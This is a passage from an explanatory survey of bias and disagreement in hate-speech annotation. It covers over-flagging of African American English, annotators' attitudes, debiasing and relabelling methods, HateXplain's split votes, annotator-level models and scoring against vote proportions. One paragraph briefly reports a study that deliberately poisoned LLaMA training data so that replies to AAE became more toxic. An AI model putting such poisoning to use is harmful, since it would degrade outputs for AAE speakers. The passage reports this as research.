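A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. The Davidson classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Annotators had labeled nearly all the AAE tweets in that dataset toxic, so a classifier could be highly accurate on them by flagging almost every one. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used the same training and test split and found that 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set were labeled toxic, leaving only 49 that were not. The 46.3% is therefore based on few tweets, and the other rows are better evidence.

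Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar gap with a much simpler classifier that only weighs words and short phrases. They trained it on each of five datasets, including these two, and ran it on tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE or mostly in white-aligned English. After training on the Founta data, it classified 17.8% of the AAE tweets as abusive and 8.0% of the others. All five datasets produced a gap in at least one category, though the gap was only 3.2% against 2.3% for a dataset that researchers had labelled for harassment.

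### How much of the gap is error

These comparisons depend on rough estimates of dialect, which correlate at only 0.21 with self-reported race, partly because many African Americans don't write in AAE on Twitter. More seriously, a swear word may raise a tweet's estimated probability of being AAE and also lead annotators to label it offensive. The labels would then correlate with estimated dialect even if annotators paid no attention to dialect.

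Sap and colleagues tested for this problem by leaving out the tweets containing each word in turn. The results barely changed, except for the correlation with the Founta hate label. This rules out any single word as the cause, but not a group of words. The comparison by stated race avoids the problem because it doesn't use the dialect model. In that comparison, the gap is a factor of about 1.5 instead of about two.

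The search terms used to collect the Davidson data could also have produced much of the correlation. They came from Hatebase, which lists "yankees", "bird" and "charlie", which are nearly always harmless, as well as words that AAE speakers use casually and annotators often call offensive. If white-aligned tweets mostly entered the dataset through the harmless terms and AAE tweets through the words often called offensive, AAE tweets would get more toxic labels even from annotators who held everyone to the same standard.

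People who write in AAE might also be rude on Twitter more often. Sap and colleagues assume that they are not, and acknowledge that testing this would require a deep understanding of the norms around profanity. Davidson and colleagues partly tested it by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The casual form of the n-word appears in 2.25% of their AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets with this word, most of the gaps between the groups narrowed and a few reversed, because classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta data labeled more than 99% of these tweets as either hateful or offensive (or abusive), whichever group had written them.

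The classifiers were therefore flagging the word, and the rest of the writer's language had little effect. This still mainly affects Black users, who use the word far more often and usually innocuously. The problem resembles the one with "gay", except that many annotators had also labelled casual uses of this word as offensive, so adding correctly labelled examples would require labels different from theirs.

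### Telling annotators the dialect

The strongest evidence that annotators misjudge AAE comes from an experiment by Sap and colleagues. They gave the same 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers and collected five judgements per tweet from each group. One group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its estimated dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race, guessed from the dialect. These are the shares of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

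| What workers saw with the tweet | Could it offend anyone? | Does it offend you? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Estimated dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the changes are statistically significant except the effect of dialect on how offensive workers themselves found the tweets. The tweets were the same, so differences in content can't explain the changes.

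But besides naming the dialect, the instructions told workers that the casual n-word and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE, and the instructions about race included sample tweets with these features marked as non-toxic. Some workers may have learned something about the dialect, while others may only have followed the hint. Sap and colleagues add that people dislike seeming prejudiced, which could also have made workers less willing to label tweets as toxic. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that this kind of priming can sometimes reinforce annotators' biases instead of suppressing them.

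The lower figures are more accurate if the label should reflect how the author's community would understand the tweet, but not if it should predict how a typical Twitter user who doesn't know AAE would react.

### Whose beliefs predict which labels

Annotators might also flag AAE because of their attitudes to Black people. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this in two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). In the first, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five were in AAE, five expressed prejudice against Black people, and five contained casual swearing. Participants then answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, support for free speech and traditionalism. Of the participants, 85% were white and 13% were Black.

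Participants who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Conservatives and strong supporters of free speech also found them less offensive. Black participants gave them slightly higher ratings than white participants, 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5.

The results for AAE were much weaker. Racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating the AAE posts as racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. They did not correlate significantly with rating the posts as offensive. Sap and colleagues had expected white participants to find AAE more offensive than Black participants did, but found no significant difference.

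The second study was closer to an ordinary annotation project, with 173 participants and 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Conservative and traditionalist participants did rate AAE posts as more offensive this time, and the association with racist beliefs fell just short of statistical significance. However, these posts could also contain swearing, and traditionalists in the first study had objected to swearing even when it was unrelated to AAE. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the research as showing that people with racist beliefs are more likely to rate AAE as toxic. The summary has the direction right, but the effect is too small to explain most of the gap in the datasets. Unfamiliarity with the dialect, which neither study measured, is at least as plausible a cause.

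*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) concerns the groups that posts mention rather than the dialect they are written in. It tried to trace annotators' stereotypes about these groups into a dataset and then into classifiers. In the first part, 857 American adults rated eight groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and liberals, for warmth and competence, and then labelled 56 posts about these groups from the social network Gab. For each extra point of competence that participants gave a group on an eight-point scale, they labelled 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech. They also disagreed less about groups they considered competent. Warmth made no significant difference.

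The second part used 27,665 Gab posts labeled by 18 trained annotators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured stereotypes here by how close each group's name was to words for competence in a language model's vocabulary. Annotators again disagreed less about groups stereotyped as competent, but this time the majority label was less likely to be hate speech. The reversal could mean that trained annotators watch more carefully for attacks on vulnerable groups, or that Gab users attack those groups more.

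In the third part, the researchers trained three types of classifier on random portions of the data, 100 times each. All three wrongly flagged more posts about groups associated with low competence or low warmth in the language data. A classifier based on the language model BERT flagged every non-hateful post that mentioned "bisexual", but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". These errors follow stereotypes, but the study doesn't show one bias passing unchanged from people to labels to classifiers, because the effect on hate labels changed direction between the first part and the second.

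### More votes and better learners

Labels correlate with dialect in both the Founta data, which has five votes per tweet, and the Davidson data, which has as few as three. If most workers misread a tweet in the same way, more votes from them would mostly make the wrong label more certain. Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of the Founta workers were in Venezuela, and question whether they knew English well enough for the task.

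A better classifier may also reproduce the labelling error more closely. In the Founta test data, Xia and colleagues found toxic labels on 71% of AAE tweets, while the figure for the whole dataset, excluding spam, is about 37%. Suppose a classifier could learn nothing about a tweet except its dialect. If it could not recognise AAE, it would fit the labels best by giving every tweet a score of 0.37. If it could, it would agree better with the annotators by giving AAE tweets a higher toxicity score of 0.71.

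Real classifiers also see the content, so a better learner can avoid some mistakes. The first two rows of the table of classifier results count AAE tweets that the classifier flagged but annotators had not. Training on the labels penalizes these mistakes, so a better learner should make fewer of them, but it does not penalize the classifier for repeating mistakes that the annotators made consistently.

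There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. On the Founta data, Davidson and colleagues' simple classifier and the neural one both favoured the abusive label about 2.2 times as strongly for AAE, although the two teams measured this differently. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, added a small amount of harmful data to the training of LLaMA models, a family of open language models. The models' replies to AAE became more toxic, while their replies to standard English changed comparatively little, and the effect was stronger in larger models. But the harmful data was added deliberately, and the effect was on the models' replies, so the result may not carry over to how they label tweets.

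### Debiased training and relabelling

Xia and colleagues tried to stop a classifier from using dialect. Their model has an encoder H, which turns a tweet x into a list of numbers, and a classifier C, which predicts the toxicity label y from those numbers. A third part, the adversary D, tries to guess from the same numbers whether the tweet is in AAE. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the encoder and classifier to minimise

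α · L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) · L(D(H(x)), 0.5)

where L is the prediction loss. The first term is low when the classifier matches the labels. The second is low when the adversary can do no better than a guess of 50%. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect.

On the Founta data, the share of AAE tweets wrongly flagged as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On the Davidson data, the share wrongly flagged as offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, which Xia and colleagues attribute to how few AAE tweets had non-toxic labels. After enough rounds of training, accuracy dropped sharply. This is hard to avoid when the labels are biased, because the predictions of a classifier that ignores dialect will not match some of them, and each mismatch counts as a mistake.

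In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared changing the labels with two training methods meant to reduce the bias. One method trains the main classifier together with a second model that is given only the dialect estimates. The second model learns the predictions that dialect alone can explain, and the researchers discard it after training. The other method removes training examples that are suspiciously easy to classify. Classifiers trained with either method still flagged AAE disproportionately.

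To change the labels, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3, an early large language model, translate AAE tweets with toxic labels into white-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the translation non-toxic, they relabelled the original as non-toxic too. This reduced the association between dialect and toxicity more than debiased training did. They present the method only as a proof of concept, with good reason. The translation can leave out an insult that was in the original, and the method depends on the classifier being accurate on white-aligned English. It could also overrule an annotator who understood the tweet and objected to it.

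### Recruiting annotators from the group concerned

*Annotators with Attitudes* recommends the simpler approach of including annotators who speak AAE, or who at least understand that its features are not toxic in themselves. Recruiting by race alone may not achieve this, since Black and white participants in that research gave AAE posts similar ratings. Black Americans also hold differing views on AAE and the n-word.

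Annotators' political commitment does not replace knowledge of the dialect either. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested. The classifier trained on it labelled 2.3% of AAE tweets as sexist, compared with 1.2% of white-aligned tweets.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared labels from separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who belonged to neither group. This design can reveal differences that a mixed pool would average away. But the paper examined how African American raters labelled posts related to their community, and someone can be good at recognising insults against Black people without knowing every idiom in AAE.

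When members of a group are hard to recruit as annotators, a model could predict their ratings instead. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained one on a dataset in which five people had rated each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). One part of their system predicts which group a comment might harm. The other predicts how individual annotators from that group would rate it, using the text, the annotators' demographic details and their answers to questions about online content. For members of the targeted group, the system's average error in predicting one person's rating was 0.73 points, compared with 0.89 for a model given no information about the annotators. For the group's average rating, the error was 0.59, compared with 0.76.

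Group identity contributed less to this than one might expect. Across all annotators, the error was 0.88 with the text alone, and adding the annotator's race did not change it. Giving the model only the annotator's gender produced an error of 1.0. All the demographic details lowered the error to 0.79, as did just three facts (race, social media use and whether the annotator thought toxic posts were a problem). Adding the survey answers to all the demographic details lowered it to 0.69. An annotator's group therefore predicts any one rating poorly, though it can still matter for an average over many people.

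The system would also need changes before it could help with AAE. It looks for the group that a comment might harm, and a friendly tweet in AAE harms nobody, so the system would not draw on AAE speakers' ratings. Fleisig and colleagues describe predicted ratings as an aid to recruiting more varied annotators, not a replacement for recruiting them.

### Tests on newer models

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a toxicity classifier still in wide use, gave AAE text toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as standard English on average, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. Such ratios can be large even when the scores are small, so we can't tell from them how many harmless posts a moderator would remove at a given cut-off. Using such a classifier to filter training data would risk removing harmless AAE along with the abuse.

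Tests of more recent systems have mostly looked at which dialect they favour. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's replies during training so that it learns to write what people like. The reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for African American English (AAE) than for mainstream white English. They often scored the mainstream version of a text higher, and favoured mainstream replies even when the user had written in AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open language models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, were more likely to continue AAE text in standard English than in AAE. Grammar such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" triggered this most strongly, so a remedy that only looked for slurs and swear words would miss it.

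A preference for standard English makes it plausible that these models would also over-flag AAE, but doesn't prove it. A model may avoid writing "ain't nobody" and still label the phrase harmless. Researchers could check by having a current language model label the 1,351 tweets from the 2019 experiment, with and without a note on the dialect, and comparing both sets of labels with the judgements of people who speak AAE.

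## HateXplain and what to do with split votes

If two annotators call a post hate speech and a third calls it merely offensive, a dataset builder has to decide whether to keep the third vote. Dropping it improves the label if the vote was a slip. But if the third annotator has a higher threshold for hate speech, dropping the vote hides an opinion that many readers may share, which is Plank's objection to majority labels. Splits are common in HateXplain, which contains 20,148 posts with three votes each. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) report in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that annotators split on 48.7% of the posts in its training set.

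### How often annotators contradict themselves

Giving annotators the same comment again can reveal slips. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used such repeats to estimate how much of the disagreement over toxicity is error. They used a version of Civil Comments with 100,696 annotations from people who had labelled the same comment more than once.

Imagine that an annotator judged the same comment many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. Gordon and colleagues call the answer they would give most often their primary label. Suppose the annotator departs from it with probability p on each occasion. Two answers to the same comment then differ with probability

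r = 2p(1 − p)

because exactly one of the two must be a departure. Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Annotators are less consistent on some comments than others, so Gordon and colleagues calculated p separately for comments with different shares of toxic votes. On comments with 55% to 60% toxic votes, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p about 0.18.

The next step corrects the votes. If a share s of the votes on a comment are toxic, the share of annotators whose primary label is toxic is

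s* = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, s* is about 0.65. Correcting for slips therefore changes the split from 60–40 to about 65–35, which leaves most of the disagreement in place. For a comment with one toxic vote out of ten, the formula gives a negative share if p is above 0.10. The method then sets the share to zero, which in effect treats the lone vote as a slip.

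Gordon and colleagues then drew ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and tested two classifiers against these labels instead of the majority label. The first was a real classifier with a popular design from a Jigsaw competition. The second was a hypothetical one that always gives the majority's answer, so it would score perfectly on majority labels.

| Classifier | Tested against | AUC | Precision | Recall |
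|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real | Primary labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Imaginary | Individual votes, uncorrected | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |
| Imaginary | Primary labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

The paper's headline figure, a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.73, compares the best published classifier with the hypothetical one. The AUC of the real classifier tested in the paper fell by about as much.

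The imaginary classifier loses recall because many toxic labels are on comments that most annotators considered acceptable. It flags every comment that most annotators called toxic, but those comments have only 49% of the individual toxic labels that remain after the correction. A moderation system that follows the majority will disappoint the people who gave the rest, however good its classifier is. Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary classifier's scores as the highest any classifier could reach, which is too strong for AUC. AUC rewards ranking, so a classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object would beat one that only answers yes or no.

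The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is error. Disagreement of all kinds lowers the imaginary classifier's AUC by 0.303, and correcting for slips restores 0.037, or 12% of that. Gordon and colleagues also estimated p without repeats, by predicting each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators. With that estimate, the correction restores 36%. The true figure may well be above 12%, because on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, the correction moved the AUC only 35.5% of the way to the score on primary labels, taken as each person's most common answer. Even so, none of this suggests that most disagreement over toxicity comes from slips.

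However, repeats reveal only inconsistency. Somebody who misreads "Keep the hell out" without its context, or "I saw his ass yesterday" without knowing the idiom, will probably misread it the same way next week, and the method counts that as a stable opinion. It removes random error but leaves systematic error mixed in with differences of judgement.

Repeated labels in Arabic also suggest that slips alone don't explain most split votes. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments in that dialect as sexist or not. On 96 comments that the annotators saw twice, they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time. By the formula above, each label then has about a 3.4% chance of being a slip. If all three annotators always held the same opinion,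 slips at that rate would split the vote on about 10% of comments, but the annotators split on 34.1%. The repeats were few, and some annotators may have remembered their first answer, so the true slip rate could be higher, but it would have to be much higher to produce that many splits.

### Asking annotators why they disagreed

Annotators can also explain their disagreements, as they did for part of *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a dataset of Reddit threads in six languages. Three people judged whether each comment in the test set was toxic and recorded what it implied, such as whom it was about and whether it attributed a situation, a quality or a behaviour to them. For a sample of English comments, the annotators then saw one another's answers, corrected their own mistakes and sorted the differences by cause.

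The annotators had given identical answers for only 38% of the comments when choosing between situation, quality and behaviour. They attributed the differences on 11% to error. For another 23%, the answers were different but all correct. For example, one comment about religion and the earthquake in Turkey implied both that Muslim Turks had been harmed and that President Erdogan had behaved badly, and annotators had described different implications. For 15%, they disagreed about the meaning but accepted each other's readings as valid. These explanations did not fully account for the remaining 13%. Across all eight questions examined, error alone explained the differences for 2% to 21% of comments.

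These results are about what a toxic comment implies, not whether a comment is toxic. Schouten and colleagues chose the sample, 47 of the 499 English comments, from those where all three annotators had agreed on the toxicity questions. The annotators were also judging their own work, and it is more comfortable to call an answer a valid interpretation than a mistake. But the two readings of the earthquake comment would have counted as a disagreement in agreement statistics, and only a second round with the annotators could show that both were right.

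### Three ways to train on split votes

HateXplain has no second round of this kind, so anyone who trains on it has to handle the split votes as they are. Its annotators chose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT on these votes in three ways. The first two, majority labels and soft labels, work as they did for Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, with the cross-entropy loss L summed over three labels. For a post with two votes for hate speech and one for offensive, the majority-label target is 1 for hate speech, and the soft-label targets are 0.67 for hate speech and 0.33 for offensive. For the soft labels, Muhumuza and colleagues minimised the KL divergence between the votes and the predictions, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that does not depend on the classifier.

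The third method trains one output per annotator. All annotators share the same BERT model, but each has a separate final layer, or head, which learns to predict that person's votes. The total loss on a post is

Σᵢ L(yᵢ, qᵢ)

where i runs over the annotators who voted on it, yᵢ is each one's label and qᵢ is the output of that person's head. If all the heads gave the same output, this sum would equal the soft-label loss multiplied by the number of annotators. The method can therefore only improve on soft labels if the heads learn how annotators differ, and for that each annotator has to have labelled enough posts. Muhumuza and colleagues gave a head to each of the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts. To classify a new post, they averaged the probabilities from all the heads.

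| Result on the HateXplain test set | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, split posts with the label "hate speech" | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy, split posts with the label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
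| Average confidence when wrong, posts split between hate speech and offensive | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

All three classifiers were much less accurate on split posts, and neither of the more elaborate methods helped. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training will solve the problem, because the labels on these posts were never reliable. They think dataset builders should change how they collect labels, and suggest replacing separate categories with a scale of harm from 1 to 5 and recruiting annotators from the communities the posts discuss. They add that these annotators would be reading abuse aimed at themselves and would need proper pay, warnings and psychological support.

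They also argue that disagreement is concentrated on the boundary between hate speech and offensiveness. Of the 950 split posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) had votes only for those two labels. In the other 57%, at least one annotator had called the post normal, so most of the disputes were about whether the post was objectionable at all. The paper attaches a significance test to the 42.6%, but the test is for a different finding, that posts labelled offensive split more often (67.9%) than posts labelled hate speech (50.5%) or normal (35.5%). Some of this difference is expected on any three-step scale, since annotators can depart from the middle label in two directions.

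### What accuracy on a split post measures

The accuracy figures compare each prediction with the majority label, which Muhumuza and colleagues themselves call unreliable on split posts. If two annotators say "hate speech" and one says "offensive", a classifier that answers "offensive" is marked wrong even though it agrees with one of the three. An annotator chosen at random would match the majority label on such a post two times in three, so the classifiers should be judged against 67% there rather than 100%.

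Even 67% is generous as a human benchmark, because it scores annotators against a label that their own votes helped decide. Suppose that 60% of all possible annotators would call each of a large set of posts hate speech and 40% would call it offensive. The best a classifier can do is always predict "hate speech". Three random annotators will agree unanimously on some posts and split on others by chance. The classifier will match the majority label on 77% of the unanimous posts and 60% of the split ones. Its accuracy is 17 points lower on the split posts, even though all the posts are equally disputed among the full pool of annotators.

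HateXplain only partly fits this example. Many of its unanimous posts are probably clear cases, and some split posts have a clear answer that one annotator missed. But the example shows that even a perfectly trained model would score lower on split posts, so the gap between 80% and 58% is poor evidence that training on majority or soft labels has failed.

On split posts, 57.9% of predictions from the classifier trained on majority labels matched the majority, 29.1% matched a dissenting annotator, and 13% matched no annotator. Muhumuza and colleagues report that about 70% matched the majority, but that figure seems to include the predictions that matched no annotator. Among the predictions that matched an annotator, two-thirds agreed with the majority, the same rate as expected from a randomly chosen annotator.

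The drop from 45.4% to 24.5% on posts labelled offensive is a real difference between methods, since the posts and labels are the same. But the classifier with one head per annotator averaged all 106 heads, which combines the votes again and replaces the three people who voted on the post with 106 who mostly did not. Some heads had learned from as few as 50 posts. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can obscure minority views that individual heads have learned. Their experiment shows that averaging the heads works badly on HateXplain, but it doesn't show that individual votes are useless for training.

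The experiment supports soft labels more than the conclusion suggests. When annotators split two to one, the votes justify a confidence of about 0.67 at most in either label. When wrong on a boundary post, the classifier trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the one trained on soft labels, and the two were about equally accurate. The averaged heads had a lower confidence, 0.50, but they were less accurate on split posts, and averaging over people who disagree lowers confidence in any case. For a moderator who sends uncertain posts to a human, the soft labels gave a modest improvement with almost no drawback.

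### Whether the annotators read the same words

Muhumuza and colleagues also tested whether careless reading caused the splits on the boundary. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their label, so the researchers could compare the highlights of two people who labelled the same post. They measured overlap as the number of words both people highlighted divided by the number at least one of them highlighted. If one annotator marks four words and another marks three of those and one other word, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

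Pairs of annotators who chose different labels had an average overlap of 0.586 in the words they marked, compared with 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label. This difference is small enough to be chance. In 58.2% of the pairs with different labels, the overlap was at least 0.5, and a noticeable number had marked exactly the same words. If inattention had caused the splits, pairs with different labels should have overlapped less than pairs with the same label.

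This is decent evidence against inattention, though not against every kind of error. In a short post with one slur, almost anyone would highlight the slur, even if they had read the rest carelessly. Two annotators might also highlight the same word, such as "-ass", but choose different labels because only one knows how AAE speakers use it, and the other would be mistaken. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that they cannot separate differences in threshold from noise with three annotators per post and no information about who those annotators were.

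### Evidence for keeping individual votes

Other research is more favourable to training on individual votes. Muhumuza and colleagues took their third method from *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022). They summarise that paper as showing that majority voting loses information on subjective tasks and that models with one output per annotator can recover minority views. If so, the sparse labels, the averaging or both may explain the poor result on HateXplain.

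Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) make a related case in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*. They compared a model trained on a single combined label with one that takes a text and an annotator as input and predicts that annotator's label. They used three datasets of offensive or hateful posts, each with 10,440 to 45,318 texts. They measured the probability a model gave to the correct training label, averaged over training. Researchers often read a consistently low value as a sign that the label is wrong.

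The model trained on combined labels was less confident where annotators disagreed more, with correlations between confidence and agreement of 0.37 to 0.45, although it never saw the individual votes. The annotator-level model showed the same pattern and was generally much more confident in majority votes than in minority votes. But on texts where the first model gave the combined label a probability below 0.5, the annotator-level model was more confident in the minority votes. Anand and colleagues take this to mean that the annotator-level model learned from opinions that the combined label discards.

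A simpler explanation for part of this is that they selected texts on which the first model doubted the combined label. If a text looks plainly offensive but three of five annotators missed the insult, both models will lean towards the two who noticed it. The annotator-level model would then favour the minority without having learned anything about individual annotators. The result is good evidence that minority votes often contain information, but weaker evidence that the model learned who holds which view. Confidence during training also doesn't show how well a model would predict an annotator's votes on new texts.

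*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) deals directly with the averaging. It also trains a model to predict each annotator's label, but the person using the model decides who is represented by assigning jury seats to annotators with particular characteristics. The system fills the seats with annotators drawn from the dataset, predicts how each would vote, and repeats this with many different juries. It takes the mean vote within each jury and then the median of those means, so a few unusual draws have little effect on the verdict.

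The choice of jury can reverse a decision without any change in the individual predictions. Suppose that 20 of 106 annotators belong to the group a post is about. The model gives each of them a 90% probability of objecting and each of the other 86 a 20% probability. The average over everybody is 33%, so the post stays up. If half the seats go to members of the group, the average is 55% and the post comes down. Averaging the predictions for all annotators is also a choice of jury, because it gives each group seats in proportion to its share of the people who signed up for the annotation work.

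Jury learning makes the weighting explicit, but it needs information about annotators that HateXplain lacks, so Muhumuza and colleagues could not test it. A jury's verdict also depends on how accurate its predicted votes are, and Fleisig and colleagues' system predicted one person's ratings less accurately than a group's average.

### Scoring a model against all the votes

If the aim is to represent everyone who voted, the majority label is the wrong thing to score against. The organisers of the Learning with Disagreements competitions, which include *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), compare predictions with the whole set of votes. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe the measures in the third competition. One is the error rate for predicting each annotator's label. The other, for categories, is the Manhattan distance between the predicted and actual proportions of votes, which for two labels is

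MD = 2|s − ŝ|

where s is the actual share of "yes" votes and ŝ the predicted share. If two of three annotators call a comment sexist, a prediction of 0.6 has a distance of 0.13. A flat "yes" has 0.67 and a flat "no" has 1.33. A model that only answers yes or no therefore always loses points on split comments, even when it agrees with the majority.

Which system ranks highest can depend on how systems are scored. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, each labeled by six annotators. The team that ranked highest when scored against majority labels ranked between 14th and 16th when scored against the proportions of votes.

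Which kind of score is right depends on the purpose. Moderators still need a single decision, and Gordon and colleagues point out in their work on deconvolution that a model could predict the proportions perfectly and still make decisions that many users dislike. A low Manhattan distance is useful to someone who wants to know how readers will react, but it is little help in deciding whether the platform should act.

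### The same comparison in Arabic

Bazaid and Zubiaga ran a fairer test of one output per annotator than the HateXplain data allowed. The same three people had labelled every comment in a dialect, so each person's output had about 1,500 training comments, and the model had to predict the votes of the same people it was trained on. The researchers trained two Arabic language models with each of the three methods and scored the results in both ways.

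When scored against majority labels, the methods were almost equal, with an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for "sexist" and "not sexist") between 0.751 and 0.755. There was no collapse like the one on HateXplain's offensive posts, which supports the view that sparse data and averaging caused at least part of it. The average Manhattan distance from the vote proportions was 0.508 for majority labels, 0.486 for soft labels and 0.470 for one output per annotator. Supporters of individual votes would predict this order, but the differences are small. Only 5 of 16 comparisons with majority labels were statistically significant, and one of those showed a larger distance, not a smaller one.

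Soft labels mostly shifted error from split comments to unanimous ones. They brought predictions closer to the votes on split comments in seven of eight tests, but moved predictions further from the votes on unanimous comments in six. A model that becomes less certain about everything will show this pattern, because lower certainty helps when the vote is two to one and hurts when it is unanimous. In HateXplain, too, soft labels lowered confidence without improving accuracy.

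Split comments were also harder to classify in Arabic. The researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with a definition of sexism and a few examples. It and the models trained on majority labels were wrong on 30% to 45% of split comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. An annotator chosen at random from the three would be counted as wrong on 33% of the split comments.

The trained models and GPT-5.6 Terra had similar error rates but tended to make opposite errors. The trained models tended to miss comments that two of the three annotators had labeled sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag comments that only one annotator had labeled sexist, doing so in 51% to 59% of such cases. Of 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and the trained models got right, 35 were religious advice or rules about modesty, such as a remark that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had labeled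 23 of those 35 not sexist.

Part of this may depend on whose threshold a model matches. Two of the Moroccan annotators called just over half of the test comments sexist, and the third called 35% sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the first two on 83% to 85% of comments and with the third on 73%. The trained models agreed with all three about equally. A platform that replaced a trained model with GPT-5.6 Terra would in effect adopt the stricter annotators' standard, and could not tell this from the macro-F1 scores on the combined test set (0.799 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.771 for the better trained model).

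GPT-5.6 Terra did better when the prompt asked how many of three annotators would call the comment sexist than when it asked for a verdict. The Manhattan distance on the combined test set fell from 0.467 to 0.398, and macro-F1 rose slightly to 0.809. Four smaller models built for Arabic did worse with the vote-count prompt in nearly every test, and one of them answered "3" for almost every comment.

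### Flagging split comments, or leaving them out

Muhumuza and colleagues suggest flagging disputed posts for human review. This requires a model to recognise them from the text alone, which models so far do poorly. *What Majority Labels Hide* measured how often a split comment got a higher uncertainty score than a unanimous one, where guessing would give 0.5. The trained models reached 0.58 to 0.67. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.59 to 0.60, and GPT-5.6 Terra did about as well as that classifier or worse.

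English data with graded ratings gives a similar picture. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* tested models on three datasets, on scales of three or five points. The best correlations between predicted and actual variance in the ratings were 0.39 for offensiveness, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity. The paper also measures outright opposition, as opposed to mild differences, with the index

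2 · min(P_low, P_high) · (1 − P_mid)

where the three terms are the shares of low, high and middle ratings. One tweet joked that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three annotators rated it not offensive and three rated it offensive, so the index is 1, its maximum. Models usually underestimated the index for such texts, which are the ones a human reviewer would most need to see. The toxicity ratings came from a five-point scale like the one that Muhumuza and colleagues recommend. A finer scale can record how far apart people are, but it won't necessarily bring them together.

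Another option is to leave split comments out of the training data. According to Bazaid and Zubiaga, one Algerian Arabic dataset kept only the comments on which all three annotators agreed. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the remaining comments are no longer a fair sample. In HateXplain's test set, removing the split posts would cut the share labelled offensive from 28% to 18% and raise the share labelled normal from 41% to 52%. A classifier trained on the remaining posts would get fewer examples of mild insults, and the fewest examples of the cases that human moderators find hardest.

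The same selection makes test results look better than they are. The HateXplain classifier trained on majority labels is right 80% of the time on unanimous posts but 69% overall, and real users also write posts that annotators disagree about. Gordon and colleagues object to the practice for this reason. A dataset builder can also make this selection by accident, by using a model to search for wrong labels and removing those it assigns low confidence. Anand and colleagues found that models assign the lowest confidence to labels on disputed texts, so this search will remove honest minority opinions and contested majority labels along with the mistakes.

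## Searching eleven safety datasets for wrong labels

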